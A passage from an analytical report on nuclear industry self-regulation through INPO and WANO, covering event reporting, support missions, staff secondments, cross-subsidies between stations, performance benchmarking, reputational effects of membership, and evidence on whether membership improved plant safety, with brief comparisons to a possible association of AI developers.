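In a pool of 440 reactors, the precursor from the earlier example would occur about every 14 months. If the first station takes the full 90 days to report it, there is roughly a 20% chance that another reactor will have the same problem before the report arrives. Reporting within six business days cuts that chance to about 2%. In 2007, stations typically reported events in less than 50 days. That is probably fast enough for a worn part but too slow for a fault that could cause an accident next week.

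Missing reports matter more when the precursor is rare. Suppose members report only half of all occurrences. The worldwide pool would still receive, on average, more than four reports of the 1-in-500 precursor in ten years. But if the precursor happens once in 5,000 reactor-years, the chance that the pool receives no report of it in ten years rises from 41% to 64%.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much WANO's members leave out, since only members can see its archive. Even WANO would have trouble telling from the number of reports alone. A station that sends in few reports may be running well, withholding reports, or failing to notice problems. At Davis-Besse, a cavity went unreported because nobody knew about it.

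Governments report events through a separate system, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs with the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Member states submitted 246 reports to it between 2015 and 2017 (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2020), an average of 82 a year for the whole world, compared with INPO's 2,000 from the United States alone. The governments' system is for events of potential safety significance, while INPO's also takes in much smaller ones, so the gap does not prove that governments hide events. But a country can report everything the governments' system asks for while its plants keep most of their useful experience to themselves.

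INPO's policy is to give WANO all its event reports and guidelines, but it says that increasingly complex American export controls have limited this sharing in recent years. A foreign operator may therefore miss a lesson that INPO would otherwise have shared.

### Lessons that operators receive and do not apply

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out the power that its cooling systems needed. Flooding had already disabled safety equipment at a nuclear plant in France in 1999, and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 had flooded pumps at one in India. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that Fukushima Daiichi's owner, TEPCO, and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. TEPCO had not protected the plant against such a tsunami. More reports of floods might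 have added to the pressure on the company, but lack of information was not its main problem.

WANO could do little about stations that ignored its reports if it rarely checked on them. According to the IAEA's older description, WANO's long-term goal was to review each reactor at least once every six years, so a station could have ignored an SOER for years before anyone from WANO asked about it. WANO shortened the wait after Fukushima by moving to four-year reviews.

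WANO also began tracking what stations did with its recommendations. In 2014, according to WANO, its peer review teams started using information from a database called the SOER Implementation Tracking System. The same year, it compared the weaknesses reviewers had found at plants with those in event reports, and several matched. WANO acknowledged that it still had much to do before its programmes worked together properly.

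It is easier to record in a database that a station has responded to an SOER than to show that the response was any good. A manager can hold the required discussion of a case study in an afternoon and change nothing. INPO describes an evaluation in which team members reviewing a station's response to an SOER found a transformer problem that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure. INPO presents this as a success for the SOER, and it was, but the station already had the report and had not fixed the problem before the team arrived.

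## How do support missions and loaned staff work, and who gains from them?

A station that doesn't know how to act on a report about another plant's failure may need a visit from someone who has already solved the same problem. INPO and WANO arrange such visits and draw many of the visitors from other members. They also borrow members' employees for longer periods. A plant that does a job well therefore has to lend some of its best people so that other plants can learn to do it.

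### From request to follow-up

A station usually requests a support mission, which INPO used to call an assistance visit. INPO may also suggest one if it sees a weakness that the station hasn't raised. The mission can cover a single technical problem or the way managers run the plant.

INPO then chooses the visitors, normally some of its own staff and some peers from industry. If a station wants help with a maintenance task, INPO looks for somebody from a plant that does that task especially well. That plant need not be good at everything, so a station can receive help with its pumps and lend out its chemist in the same year. The teams are small, and in 2006 INPO made 289 assistance visits with 327 industry peers, on average little more than one per visit.

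For INPO's technical review visits, which examine problems that many plants share, a team typically spends a week preparing and a week at the station. A support mission in which one or two people advise on a narrow subject may well take less time. WANO has run a mission for Ukraine's operators entirely online because of the war, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO prepares for growth of new nuclear*.

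After the visit, the station gets a written report with a diagnosis and, in most cases, methods and plans for improvement. In 2007 INPO said that it checked back about six months later. It also tracked how often its evaluators found a weakness similar to one from the station's previous evaluation, and this measure had been improving since 2005. This is useful to track because a station can satisfy its visitors and then slip back into old habits. But two years of improvement isn't much evidence, and the stations knew that evaluators would return to the same weaknesses.

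The drawback of asking for help is that the station admits a problem to the organisation that will later grade it, and its insurer may read the resulting evaluation report. INPO says it distinguishes clearly between enforcing standards and working with members, but the staff who monitor a station use all the information they can get. A nervous manager might therefore prefer to keep quiet. Still, stations asked for most of the assistance visits INPO described in 2007, so the fear can't have been overwhelming. The evaluators might have found the problem anyway, and a manager who has already asked for help probably makes a better impression.

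Sometimes a station only needs an introduction. In World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, Tom Mitchell, a former chairman of WANO, gave the example of replacing steam generators. Many plants have done it, so a regional centre can put a plant that is about to start in touch with one that has finished. This takes the association a phone call, and the two plants handle the remaining work themselves.

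### How much help members receive

The United States had about 65 nuclear stations in 2006, so the 289 visits average between four and five per station. Weaker stations presumably had more, because INPO gives them priority. The senior representatives INPO assigned to the stations made another 157 visits to talk to managers and look for early signs of decline.

WANO delivered a record number of support missions in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO member support missions achieve record* (2018), though the article gives no total. WANO wanted 60% of its technical missions to address weaknesses that peer reviewers had found, and the average for operating reactors was 72%. The subjects ranged from equipment reliability and radiation protection to work planning and human error.

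The 72% shows that reviews often led to help, and members would find a review that only listed faults much less attractive. But a figure of 100% would be worrying, because reviews are four years apart and a station with a new problem could wait a long time for help.

### Monitoring between reviews

INPO began monitoring plants continuously in the second half of 2014, so that it could intervene before a decline became serious. WANO (2017) announced that its Atlanta centre would give staff similar duties for stations outside the United States, and INPO gives 2019 as the year the programme was extended to those stations. Each of INPO's monitoring leaders now follows about six stations. Twice a quarter, station managers receive a summary of INPO's view of their performance.

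WANO has since built a similar system for the rest of the world. Every quarter it collects about 60 indicators from each reactor, such as whether the maintenance backlog is growing. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* reports that WANO used more than 1,000 past peer reviews, with some help from machine learning, to work out which indicators tend to change before performance gets worse. *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026) reports that more than 400 reactors were using the system by the end of 2025.

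The monitoring results determine how much help a plant gets during the four years between peer reviews. WANO first holds a Collegial Review Meeting to check that the monitoring has identified the plant's weaknesses correctly and to decide how closely to work with the plant. WANO says this decision depends only on the plant's performance. Its experts then explain the results to the plant's leaders at an Executive Review Meeting. The support that follows can include training, leadership development and help with a recovery.

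INPO has published more detail about its own four categories, the last of which is a subset for special cases.

| Category | The station's condition | What INPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Exemplary, and able to find and correct its own weaknesses | Keeps up routine contact |
| Augmented Monitoring | Strong or exemplary, but with some gaps | Follows a detailed improvement plan, and adds targeted help if the gaps are large or progress is too slow |
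| Full Monitoring | Wider or deeper gaps, and a higher risk to the industry | Takes part in a recovery plan, along with other companies |
| Special Focus | A specific case within Full Monitoring | In 2007, set up a board of INPO and industry executives to review progress regularly |

For a station in one of the lower categories, help is no longer entirely voluntary. It can still choose which expert to ask about a pump, but it can hardly refuse a recovery plan from INPO. In the condition for staying, both *a* and *c* are larger for such a station, because it receives more help and has to accept more supervision. Its managers may not think the extra help is worth the extra supervision.

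WANO's monitoring is part of Action for Excellence, a broader effort to stay in closer contact with members. The initiative, which has goals for 2030, grew out of a 2019 meeting where WANO's governing board decided to seek better performance worldwide. Members asked for more scrutiny partly for business reasons. In NucNet's *CEO Outlines Vision As Association Moves To Address Specific Gaps In Excellence* (2022), WANO's then chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said members wanted to extend the lives of some plants and prepare the ground for new ones. They also thought nuclear power would play a bigger part in cutting carbon emissions if its plants ran better.

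### Help before a reactor starts

A company building its first reactor has no operating record to learn from. WANO created a membership category for such companies and encourages them to join as soon as they decide to build. Mitchell called the fee a "small investment" for the knowledge they would gain.

WANO assigns each new reactor unit a representative, who plans visits and training with the project's leaders, according to Kim's *WANO Services to support successful New Nuclear Reactor deployment*. The training covers safety culture, teamwork in the control room and how to make decisions when equipment is deteriorating. By 2024 WANO's significant operating experience reports contained about 236 recommendations, and Kim advises companies to consider some of them while they are still negotiating with suppliers. Otherwise a company may sign a contract for a plant that lacks a feature it later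 needs.

About 18 months before a new reactor receives its first fuel, a team visits to check whether the company will be ready to take over from the builders. The team looks at things like staffing, procedures and the training simulator, and recommends improvements. A pre-startup peer review follows, typically several weeks before fuel loading. Reviewers watch crews handle emergencies in a simulator, early enough for the plant to correct any problems they find. If the reactor still hasn't started a year or so after the review, WANO reviews it again.

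According to World Nuclear News' *WANO urges early membership for SMR projects*, WANO carried out 159 assistance missions to 53 new units between 2015 and 2023, an average of three per unit. Kim, who works for WANO, reports that about 60 new units have now started safely with its support and that most performed strongly. But since the Fukushima accident, WANO has asked every new unit to host a pre-startup review, so there is no obvious group of unassisted reactors to compare them with.

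Kim's list of remaining weaknesses is more informative. At many new units, stray material had got into the systems and damaged safety equipment, and in some cases fuel failed early. Many also had nuclear fuel on site before their fire detection and protection systems were available. WANO's help evidently didn't prevent these problems, although there might have been more without it. Kim thinks crews' skills have improved as WANO and its members have started working on them earlier in projects.

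The association also has trouble passing on what it learns from these visits. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not systematically collected the lessons from pre-startup reviews. Some of the results are on WANO's website, but newcomers cannot read them until they join. A company that delays joining may therefore design its plant without knowing about mistakes others have already made, which gives newcomers a reason to join early.

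### Two stations on probation

According to INPO's 2007 report, 27 stations presented 160 training programmes to the National Nuclear Accrediting Board for renewal in 2006. The board renewed 148 and put the other 12, all at two unnamed stations, on probation for six months. It required the two stations to improve those programmes. Both made considerable corrections and investments, and the board then renewed their accreditation.

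Assistance probably played some part, since INPO's staff help members with the self-evaluations before an accreditation decision, and members can ask for further help. But INPO credits the stations' own corrections and spending, and doesn't say who visited them or what the visitors advised. The stations were also under pressure, because probation is one of the grounds on which INPO can start the procedure that ends in suspension. A company facing that might have spent the money without any visitors. The board's decision shows that the training met its criteria again, but not that the plants had become safer.

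In the autumn of 2016, INPO noticed a rise in events involving weaknesses in operators' basic skills. In 2017 and 2018 it made more than 20 visits to stations contributing to the trend, and watched their operators in training and at work. INPO reports a lasting improvement, which it attributes to the visits and a related event report.

However, INPO had picked stations with bad recent records. Some of them had probably been unlucky as well as careless, so their records would have improved a little even without a visit. Comparing all assisted stations with all the others would instead understate the benefit, because INPO sends most help to the weakest plants, which may still look worse than the rest after improving a great deal. A fairer test would be to visit equally weak stations in random order and compare those already visited with those still waiting. Making a dangerous plant wait would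 be hard to justify, but some stations with lesser problems have to wait anyway, because INPO can't visit them all at once.

### People on loan

INPO's roughly 60 loaned staff stay for 18 to 24 months, so members have to supply 30 to 40 replacements a year. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 peers for short assignments in 2025. If each gave two weeks, the total would be about 28 working years, less than half of what the long-term loans take in a year.

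INPO gets people who know how plants work now, which its permanent staff may gradually forget. Without people on loan, it would also need many more permanent employees. The disadvantage is that they leave just as they have become experienced. They may also find it awkward to criticise a plant whose engineers could turn up at their own plant next year. (Or they may be all the stricter because they know which excuses to expect.)

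A loaned employee sees how other plants solve familiar problems, receives training and meets people throughout the industry. But two years is a long time to be away from one's own plant, and a colleague who stayed may be promoted instead.

Lending staff is partly a way for employers to train them. Mitchell said that many members regard peer visits and secondments to WANO as crucial for developing staff. A company may also lend staff to get information. Taipower, Taiwan's state-owned electricity company, posted an engineer to INPO in Atlanta to improve the exchange of information between them. The engineer was to take part in evaluations and assistance visits, learn how American plants operate and maintain their equipment, and collect information for Taipower's own nuclear units.

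How much the employer loses depends a lot on its size. A company with ten plants may have several good specialists in reactor chemistry, while a company with one plant may have only one. In the Utilities Service Alliance, a smaller group of nuclear operators, the borrowing station repays the lender's actual costs, but the lender still has to manage without the person. The lender also runs some risk that an employee who has become known across the industry will not come back.

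INPO also lends a few of its permanent staff to member companies, mainly for the employees' own development. Place was loaned to the utility Xcel Energy as vice president of nuclear fleet operations. INPO's *New Nuclear*, which is aimed at prospective members, says its loan programmes can help companies fill temporary gaps in technical skills or leadership. A new company with few experienced managers might value such a loan more than anything on INPO's website.

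### Who subsidises whom?

INPO's dues do not depend on how much help a member uses. Weak stations get priority, and the visiting experts come from plants that do the job well. Strong stations therefore subsidise weak ones and usually lend them staff as well.

In an invented example, 50 stations pay equal dues, through which they each contribute $400,000 a year to assistance, or $20 million in total. Thirty-five stations are strong, and the other 15 are weak and receive 70% of the help.

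| | Pays for assistance | Receives in help | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strong station | $400,000 | $171,000 | −$229,000 |
| Each weak station | $400,000 | $933,000 | +$533,000 |

In total, $8 million a year goes from strong stations to weak ones. The true figure would be higher, because the table leaves out the time of the experts strong stations lend.

A strong station may one day be a weak one, so part of the $229,000 resembles an insurance premium. A station with a 10% chance of being weak in any given year would receive help worth about $248,000 a year on average, which is still about $152,000 less than it contributes. It would need a 30% chance of being weak to break even, and the managers of a well-run plant are unlikely to think their risk is that high.

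Strong stations also benefit if weak ones avoid accidents. Suppose that a serious accident elsewhere would cost each strong station $500 million in closures, new rules and lost public support, and that the $8 million of subsidised help cuts the yearly chance of such an accident by 1 in 1,000. The reduction is then worth $500,000 a year to each strong station, more than twice what it pays, so the strong stations as a group gain by subsidising the help.

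A single station has less reason to pay the subsidy. It provides only a thirty-fifth of the total, so if it stopped paying and the protection shrank in proportion, it would save $229,000 and lose protection worth about $14,000. This is Olson's problem again, so each company needs other benefits to keep contributing. A company with several stations has a somewhat stronger incentive, since it bears more of the damage from an accident elsewhere and may own some of the weak stations itself.

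The subsidy also extends to other countries. Place told Gallier that INPO has staff running programmes in WANO's London office, others helping the Paris centre with the plants it took over from Moscow, and one person assigned to the new centre in Shanghai. American members pay most of INPO's costs, but the plants that benefit most may be in countries whose operators pay it nothing.

The most direct benefit to strong stations is knowledge. An engineer who spends a week helping another plant sees how it organises its work, and may notice a practice worth copying or a mistake that her own plant is about to make. Neither INPO nor WANO has put a value on this knowledge. In the example, a strong station would need to learn about $152,000 worth a year from its visits to others to break even, after allowing for the insurance. Preventing one breakdown every few years could be enough, but the station's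 accountants would have trouble identifying a breakdown that had been prevented this way.

INPO redesigned its monitoring in 2020, partly to reduce the burden on stations that consistently perform well. A WANO peer review brings about 18 to 25 people to a station. Halfway between these reviews, the station now gets a visit from a basic team of four, and INPO adds more people if the station's performance warrants it. Membership therefore takes up less of a strong station's time than before, though a station outside INPO would not have to host the team at all.

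Some assistance helps strong and weak plants alike. In 2024 INPO worked with fuel suppliers on two assistance visits to factories that make reactor fuel, and it planned a third for 2025. A visit that leads to better fuel can benefit every plant that buys from the factory, rather than just one power station. Some of those plants may belong to companies that did not pay for the visit.

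## What do comparison with peers and good standing add?

Managers whose station shuts down unexpectedly twice in a year need other plants' figures to tell whether that is bad. In the early 1980s the typical American plant had about six automatic shutdowns a year, so two would have been excellent. By 2006 the median was zero. INPO and the industry agreed on a common set of performance indicators in the mid-1980s, and WANO started a worldwide programme in the early 1990s.

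The industry calls such comparison benchmarking. It can also affect a plant's reputation, though that depends on who sees the results.

### What the associations measure

*WANO*, Sjöblom's presentation about the association, lists 13 indicators. Four concern the electricity a plant could have produced or failed to produce, two count shutdowns, and three cover injuries to staff and contractors. The other four cover the readiness of safety systems, radiation doses, leaking fuel and water chemistry.

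One of the two shutdown indicators counts unplanned automatic shutdowns, which operators call trips or scrams:

trip rate = 7,000 × number of trips / hours critical

A reactor is critical when it is sustaining a chain reaction. According to OPG's *2025 Benchmarking Report* (2025), most reactors are critical for about 7,000 hours a year, so the rate per 7,000 critical hours is usually close to the actual number of trips in a year. A reactor with one trip in 8,000 critical hours has a rate of 0.875. False alarms count, but planned tests do not.

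Trips that an operator triggers by hand don't count either. A crew that sees trouble coming can therefore keep the figure down by tripping the reactor manually before the automatic system does, which may also be the safest thing to do. The other shutdown indicator includes manual trips, and a composite index sponsored by INPO switched to that indicator in 2024.

Forced loss rate measures how much output a plant loses to unplanned problems within its managers' control. CNSC's *Performance Indicator Data Sheet*, a form from Canada's nuclear regulator, gives the formula:

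forced loss rate = FEL / (REG − (PEL + OEL)) × 100%

REG is the energy the reactor would produce if it ran at full power throughout the period. PEL is the energy lost to planned outages, OEL is the energy lost when those outages overrun, and FEL is the forced loss. Suppose a reactor could produce 8 million megawatt-hours in a year but loses 0.9 million to a planned outage, 0.1 million to an overrun and 0.14 million to breakdowns. Its forced loss rate is 0.14/(8 − 0.9 − 0.1), or 2%.

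A loss counts as planned if the plant scheduled it at least four weeks ahead. A station that can keep a worn pump going for another month may therefore turn a forced loss into a planned one. This wouldn't improve its unit capability factor, another of the 13 indicators, because planned losses lower it too. Making several indicators look good at once is harder than manipulating one.

### A plant's place among others

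Sjöblom, who was WANO's representative at the Loviisa plant in Finland, included a chart that placed Loviisa's two reactors among the world's others and marked the quartile boundaries. Ontario Power Generation (OPG) makes more detailed comparisons for its two Canadian plants, Pickering and Darlington. For most safety and reliability measures, it compares them within a group of ten plants, including these two, that have CANDU reactors, a Canadian design.

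These are some of the results for 2024. Lower is better for everything except the index.

| Measure | Full index points at | Best quartile | Median | Pickering | Darlington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, automatic and manual, per 7,000 hours | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.310 | 0.382 | 0.310 |
| Forced loss rate (%) | 1.00 | 1.32 | 2.17 | 2.79 | 7.40 |
| Leaking fuel (microcuries per gram) | 0.000500 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000169 | 0.000161 |
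| Composite index (out of 100) | n/a | 92.00 | 83.66 | 84.95 | 74.74 |

Darlington's forced loss rate was more than three times the median. OPG attributes this to breakdowns after a major refurbishment. The three-year average that determined the plant's rank covered only one of its four reactors, because the others had been out of service for at least part of that time.

Pickering rose from the third quartile of the index to the second, even though its forced loss rate had worsened. OPG attributes the rise mainly to the change in how the index is calculated, so a manager who looked only at the quartile could have mistaken it for better performance at the plant.

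The fuel results are odder still. Pickering was in the worst quarter of the group, but its reading was low enough to earn full points, and OPG treats full points as equivalent to the best quartile. That is reasonable if a lower reading would make little difference to safety. But OPG sets its safety targets as best-quartile performance, maximum index points or both, so a plant can meet the target while most of its peers do better. (OPG says it is still working to reduce fuel defects at both plants.)

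### From a gap to a copied practice

A plant can learn that it is behind its peers without learning how to improve. According to WANO (2017), members accepted the diagnosis from peer reviews and performance analysis, but did not always find the solutions as clear. WANO restructured its programmes partly in response.

WANO counts a benchmarking visit as a kind of support mission, but on these visits the staff with a problem can travel to a plant that has solved it. For example, a station with a high forced loss rate might trace most of its losses to leaks in its condenser, which turns steam back into water, and ask the association which stations handle condensers well. INPO keeps a catalogue of things that stations do especially well and shares it with members on request.

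The station then sends an engineer and a maintenance supervisor to the better plant. They watch how its crews look for leaks, ask who decides when to replace a tube, and bring back the procedures. They adapt these to their own equipment and train their crews. If the forced loss rate falls over the next few years, the visit probably helped.

A plant can easily copy the wrong thing from a better performer. The better plant's results may come from newer tubes or cleaner cooling water and owe little to its inspections. *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices* (Zhou, Luo and Lee, 2026) suggests three conditions for calling something a best practice. It should support WANO's published performance objectives, it should have worked repeatedly at more than one plant, and other plants should be able to adopt it with suitable changes. Seeing a practice at one excellent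 plant is therefore not enough to show that it meets the second condition.

Even a good practice may not work elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues studied Japan, China and South Korea, and found obstacles in differing reactor types, ages and digital control systems, and in regulation and politics. It can also be hard to tell which practice worked. OPG has said that it is difficult to isolate the savings from any one of its improvement actions because their effects overlap.

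Some useful examples come from outside the membership. In 2006 and 2007, INPO took utilities that were planning new reactors to see nuclear companies in France and Japan, an aircraft company, and a coal plant with advanced controls. A company could arrange trips like the last two on its own.

### Could anyone else supply the comparisons?

Comparisons need matching definitions. If one plant counted manual trips and its neighbour did not, the plant that reported more fully would look worse. Somebody also has to check the figures, and companies have to trust whoever holds them. An association is well placed to meet all three needs, since its members agree on the definitions and its reviewers visit the plants.

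But governments collect some of the same data. The IAEA keeps a database of the world's reactors, and its *PRIS-WEDAS User's Manual to the Web Enabled Data Acquisition System for PRIS* was written partly to keep the reporting consistent. The American regulator, the NRC, has its own indicator for unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours, according to its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2025). Zhou and colleagues were able to compare individual reactors' output and forced losses using public data, and an operator outside WANO could do the same.

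A peer-review body that made its members' reports public would have more trouble getting information that companies share only in confidence. A company might not report a growing maintenance backlog to WANO so readily if journalists could read about it. WANO marks some data as invalid, and OPG leaves those figures out of its calculations.

Commercial competition limits the data that even a trusted association can collect. Many American utilities compete to sell electricity, and INPO accepts that some data on costs and power marketing should stay private. OPG gets its cost comparisons from a separate body, the Electric Utility Cost Group. OPG uses six peer groups in all, so an operator that lost one source of comparisons might still have several others.

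A small group may not provide enough data for a comparison. Only two CANDU operators, OPG and Bruce Power, gave the cost group their data, and OPG did not consider that enough. It used a wider group of North American plants and adjusted for refurbishment, technology and age. When the peers are this different, the result depends heavily on the adjustments, which cut Darlington's cost from $115.93 per megawatt-hour to $42.58.

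Anonymity is also hard to preserve with few members. If two companies see their average, each can work out the other's figure exactly. With three, each can work out the average of the other two and may be able to guess their individual figures. A young association of AI developers could have this problem, and quartiles would mean little with four members.

### Who sees how well a member is doing?

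**Fellow executives** have the best view of how a member compares with its peers. For its 1983 workshop for chief executives, INPO prepared indicators of how far each station took part in its programmes and assessed each station's overall performance. That assessment became a score from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety), which INPO tells the chief executive privately after each evaluation. By 2007, no station had received a 5 for more than a decade. The number of stations scoring 1 or 2 had stayed fairly constant while the standards rose, so a plant that did not improve would probably have received a worse score.

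The score is private, but others in the industry can probably tell when a plant is struggling. Evaluation teams include staff from other utilities and an executive adviser from the industry, all of whom see the plant. OPG's internal benchmarking report also names the plants it compares. A chief executive may care a great deal about not looking incompetent to peers who understand the work and may be future employers. Insurers and company boards also use evaluation results.

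**Professionals choosing an employer** can learn about a plant from colleagues who have reviewed it or worked there. Plants had reason to care about their reputation among recruits in 2007, when the industry expected up to 27% of its workforce to become eligible for retirement within five years. But INPO's account of recruitment at the time focused on scholarships, college programmes and training, and did not mention a plant's standing as an attraction. Good engineers may well prefer good plants, but they may care more about pay and location.

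Membership has a more practical value for workers. By July 2006 all of INPO's member utilities had agreed to accept generic training from a shared online system, and within another year more than 28,000 workers had used it. Workers who move between plants may therefore have less training to repeat, which would make a company outside the arrangement a slightly less convenient place to work.

**The public and officials** see less, because they can find out that a company belongs to WANO but its peer review reports are confidential. After Fukushima, a WANO commission recommended improving the association's credibility and visibility (WANO 2015), but an association can become more visible without revealing how well its members perform.

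Officials can sometimes see more. INPO encourages stations to let the NRC read their evaluation results on site. The Ontario Energy Board, which regulates OPG's prices, wanted clear and consistent comparisons with the industry, and outside authors prepared a benchmarking report for OPG (2009) partly to satisfy the board. OPG's public *2025 Nuclear Performance Scorecard* (2025) now gives each plant's index and forced loss rate. Its peers' data remain confidential, and OPG removes the plants' names before releasing its benchmarking report. So a member can publish some of its own results, though a plant with poor results has little reason to do so.

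### What membership signals

Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so membership doesn't show that an operator is unusually safe. Having had a peer review doesn't show this either, since WANO has told its members that every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received one (WANO, 2019).

An invented industry shows why leaving could still be damaging. Suppose it has 100 operators, 80 careful and 20 careless, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. If all of them belong, a member has an 80% chance of being careful, which outsiders already knew. Now suppose one careful operator leaves because of the cost, and four careless ones leave to escape inspection.

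| Situation | Members | Chance a member is careful | Nonmembers | Chance a nonmember is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone belongs | 100 | 80% | 0 | n/a |
| Five have left | 95 | 83% | 5 | 20% |
| A new association has ten members, nine of them careful | 10 | 90% | 90 | 79% |

The departures barely improve the reputation of the companies that stay, but an outsider would be right to suspect a company that left of carelessness. A careful operator might therefore keep paying its dues just to avoid that suspicion.

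How much leaving harms a company's reputation depends on who has most reason to leave. Strong stations subsidise weak ones, so a well-run company might leave because it was tired of subsidising others. If outsiders thought that was the usual reason, leaving would do little harm to a company's reputation and might even look like confidence.

In the new association, by contrast, joining improves a company's reputation a little, and staying out barely harms it. A company that stays out has a 79% chance of being careful, compared with 80% for the industry as a whole, so nobody has much reason to ask why it hasn't joined. A young association therefore can't rely on embarrassment to recruit members and has to offer them something else. It could set strict entry requirements to make membership more impressive, but it would then take longer to reach the point where nearly every company belongs and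 absence looks suspicious.

An industry with few companies may reach that point sooner. If four of five frontier AI developers belonged to an association, everybody would know which one didn't. But a well-known developer could publish its own safety results and argue that it didn't need the association, and outsiders who couldn't see the members' results would have trouble telling whether it was right.

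## Do these benefits explain why nuclear operators stay and improve?

No American operator has given up INPO membership while running a nuclear plant, so nobody can compare companies that lost the benefits with companies that kept them. American plants run far better than they did in 1979, but INPO was only one of several things that changed after Three Mile Island.

### Why nobody leaves

The utilities joined before they could know what the benefits were worth. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every utility running or building a nuclear plant belonged to INPO by the end of 1980, when the institute was about a year old. INPO had not yet begun scoring plants, and its training academy did not open until 1985. The utilities probably joined so quickly because they feared another accident and what the government might do after one.

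It's harder to say why companies stayed. They would stay if the benefits were excellent, but also if the benefits were mediocre and leaving were ruinous. In the condition for staying, trouble with insurers lowers *o*, perhaps below zero, which increases the exclusion loss without making membership more useful. When INPO described in 2007 how suspension would affect a utility, it mentioned continued operation and insurance, but not the event reports and expert visits the utility would lose.

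INPO has also put pressure on members without suspending them. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it twice chose to show its assessment to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A shutdown hurts a utility far more than losing access to INPO's website. The lack of suspensions therefore doesn't show that the benefits were enough to keep every member compliant.

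There is some evidence that the benefits attract companies by themselves. The suppliers and foreign operators in INPO's programmes in 2007 did not need its approval to keep an American reactor insured, and they took part anyway. (A supplier may mostly have wanted to stay close to its customers.)

### What improved, and what else changed

A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a percentage of what it would produce if it always ran at full power. According to INPO, the typical American plant had a capacity factor of 63% in the early 1980s, and by 2007 the median was above 91%, so a reactor of the same size was producing about 44% more electricity. Over the same period, automatic shutdowns became rare, and radiation doses and industrial accident rates fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

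INPO attributes these gains to the industry's efforts, with INPO's support, to do more than regulations required. But regulation also became much stricter. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the Three Mile Island accident as a natural experiment because it caused a sudden and lasting increase in the intensity of the NRC's safety regulation. State commissions also began to disallow more of the utilities' operating costs, so the companies had to bear costs they might otherwise have passed on to customers. A badly run plant therefore became more expensive to own at about the time INPO was founded.

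American utilities went from 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 to 71 by 1988, and their training staff grew eightfold in a decade. Both the NRC and INPO had pushed for better training, so it would be hard to separate their effects even with complete records.

In *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a master's thesis at MIT, Khan (1998) used a computer model to try to isolate INPO's effect. Khan simulated how information flows through the industry and linked the simulation to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, summarises the result as fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. Such a model can show that INPO's help could plausibly produce these gains, but it is much weaker evidence that INPO did produce them, because the result depends on how much learning the modeller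 assumes.

### The risk of an unplanned outage

David and colleagues used shutdown records from 47 plants that were in commercial operation before 1976, which gave them several years of data from before the accident. They divided the records from 1976 to 1991 into 5,349 operating spells, each ending when the plant next shut down for any reason.

For each spell they estimated the hazard of an unplanned outage, which is roughly the chance that a plant that has already run for *t* days will have an unplanned outage on the next day. Their model has the form

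h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α + βx)

The baseline h₀(t) is the same for all plants and can take any shape, so the model can account for plants being more likely to shut down soon after starting up. The term βx adjusts for circumstances such as the time since the last refuelling. The remaining term, α, has a separate value for each plant in each period and measures the part of the plant's risk that the baseline and βx don't explain.

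Comparing the same plant in two periods under similar circumstances cancels the baseline, so the ratio of the two hazards is exp(α₂ − α₁). At Brunswick 2 in North Carolina, for example, the risk fell from 2.03 times the average before the accident to 0.60 times that average, a drop of 70%.

| Period | Average length of a spell (days) | Spells ending in an unplanned outage | Average risk, with 1976–79 as 1 |
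|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 26.1 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1980–85 | 32.9 | 67% | 0.80 |
| 1986–91 | 53.3 | 61% | 0.51 |

The risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and did not rise significantly at any. Most of the improvement came from plants that had started out badly. Of the 15 riskiest plants before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 least risky.

We would expect this pattern if INPO helped the weakest plants most. But the NRC was pressing the same plants, and in the late 1980s it kept several shut for years because it thought they were unsafe. Every utility had joined INPO by 1980, so the study had no nonmembers to compare with members. David and colleagues do not try to separate INPO's effects from the NRC's, and in their abstract they credit "NRC-led efforts".

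Staff experience alone doesn't explain the fall in risk well. Plants usually improve as their staff gain experience, but that improvement tends to slow after the first decade, and the biggest fall in risk came when many of these plants were already in their second decade.

The second explanation is regression to the mean, since some of the worst plants may have been unlucky in the 1970s. David and colleagues reply that plants with exceptionally low risk should then have got worse, and they didn't. This isn't fully convincing, since an industry-wide improvement could have offset their worse luck. But regression to the mean cannot explain why the average risk across all plants fell by half.

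The study also suggests that operators could learn a lot from one another. Before the accident, Brunswick 2 had about four times the outage risk of Cooper Station in Nebraska, although both had General Electric reactors of similar size and age. Reactors that shared a site and an operator performed similarly in 10 of 11 cases. Management therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, and reviewers from a better-run plant might be able to improve it. A decade of shared reports and visits had reduced the risk, but in 1986–91 the riskiest plant still had more than eight times the risk of the safest, about the same ratio as before.

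The financial gain was large enough to matter to a utility. The 27 improved plants together lost 125 fewer days a year to unplanned outages, which saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity. The saving at these plants alone roughly matched INPO's entire 1985 budget of $44 million, but nobody knows how much of the saving INPO caused. At the 19 plants whose risk did not change significantly, losses from unplanned outages rose.

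Fewer outages also do not guarantee safety. The least risky plant in the sample before the accident was Three Mile Island's Unit 1, the twin of the reactor that melted down. Its valve had the same flaw, which hadn't yet caused much trouble.

### Selling the plants

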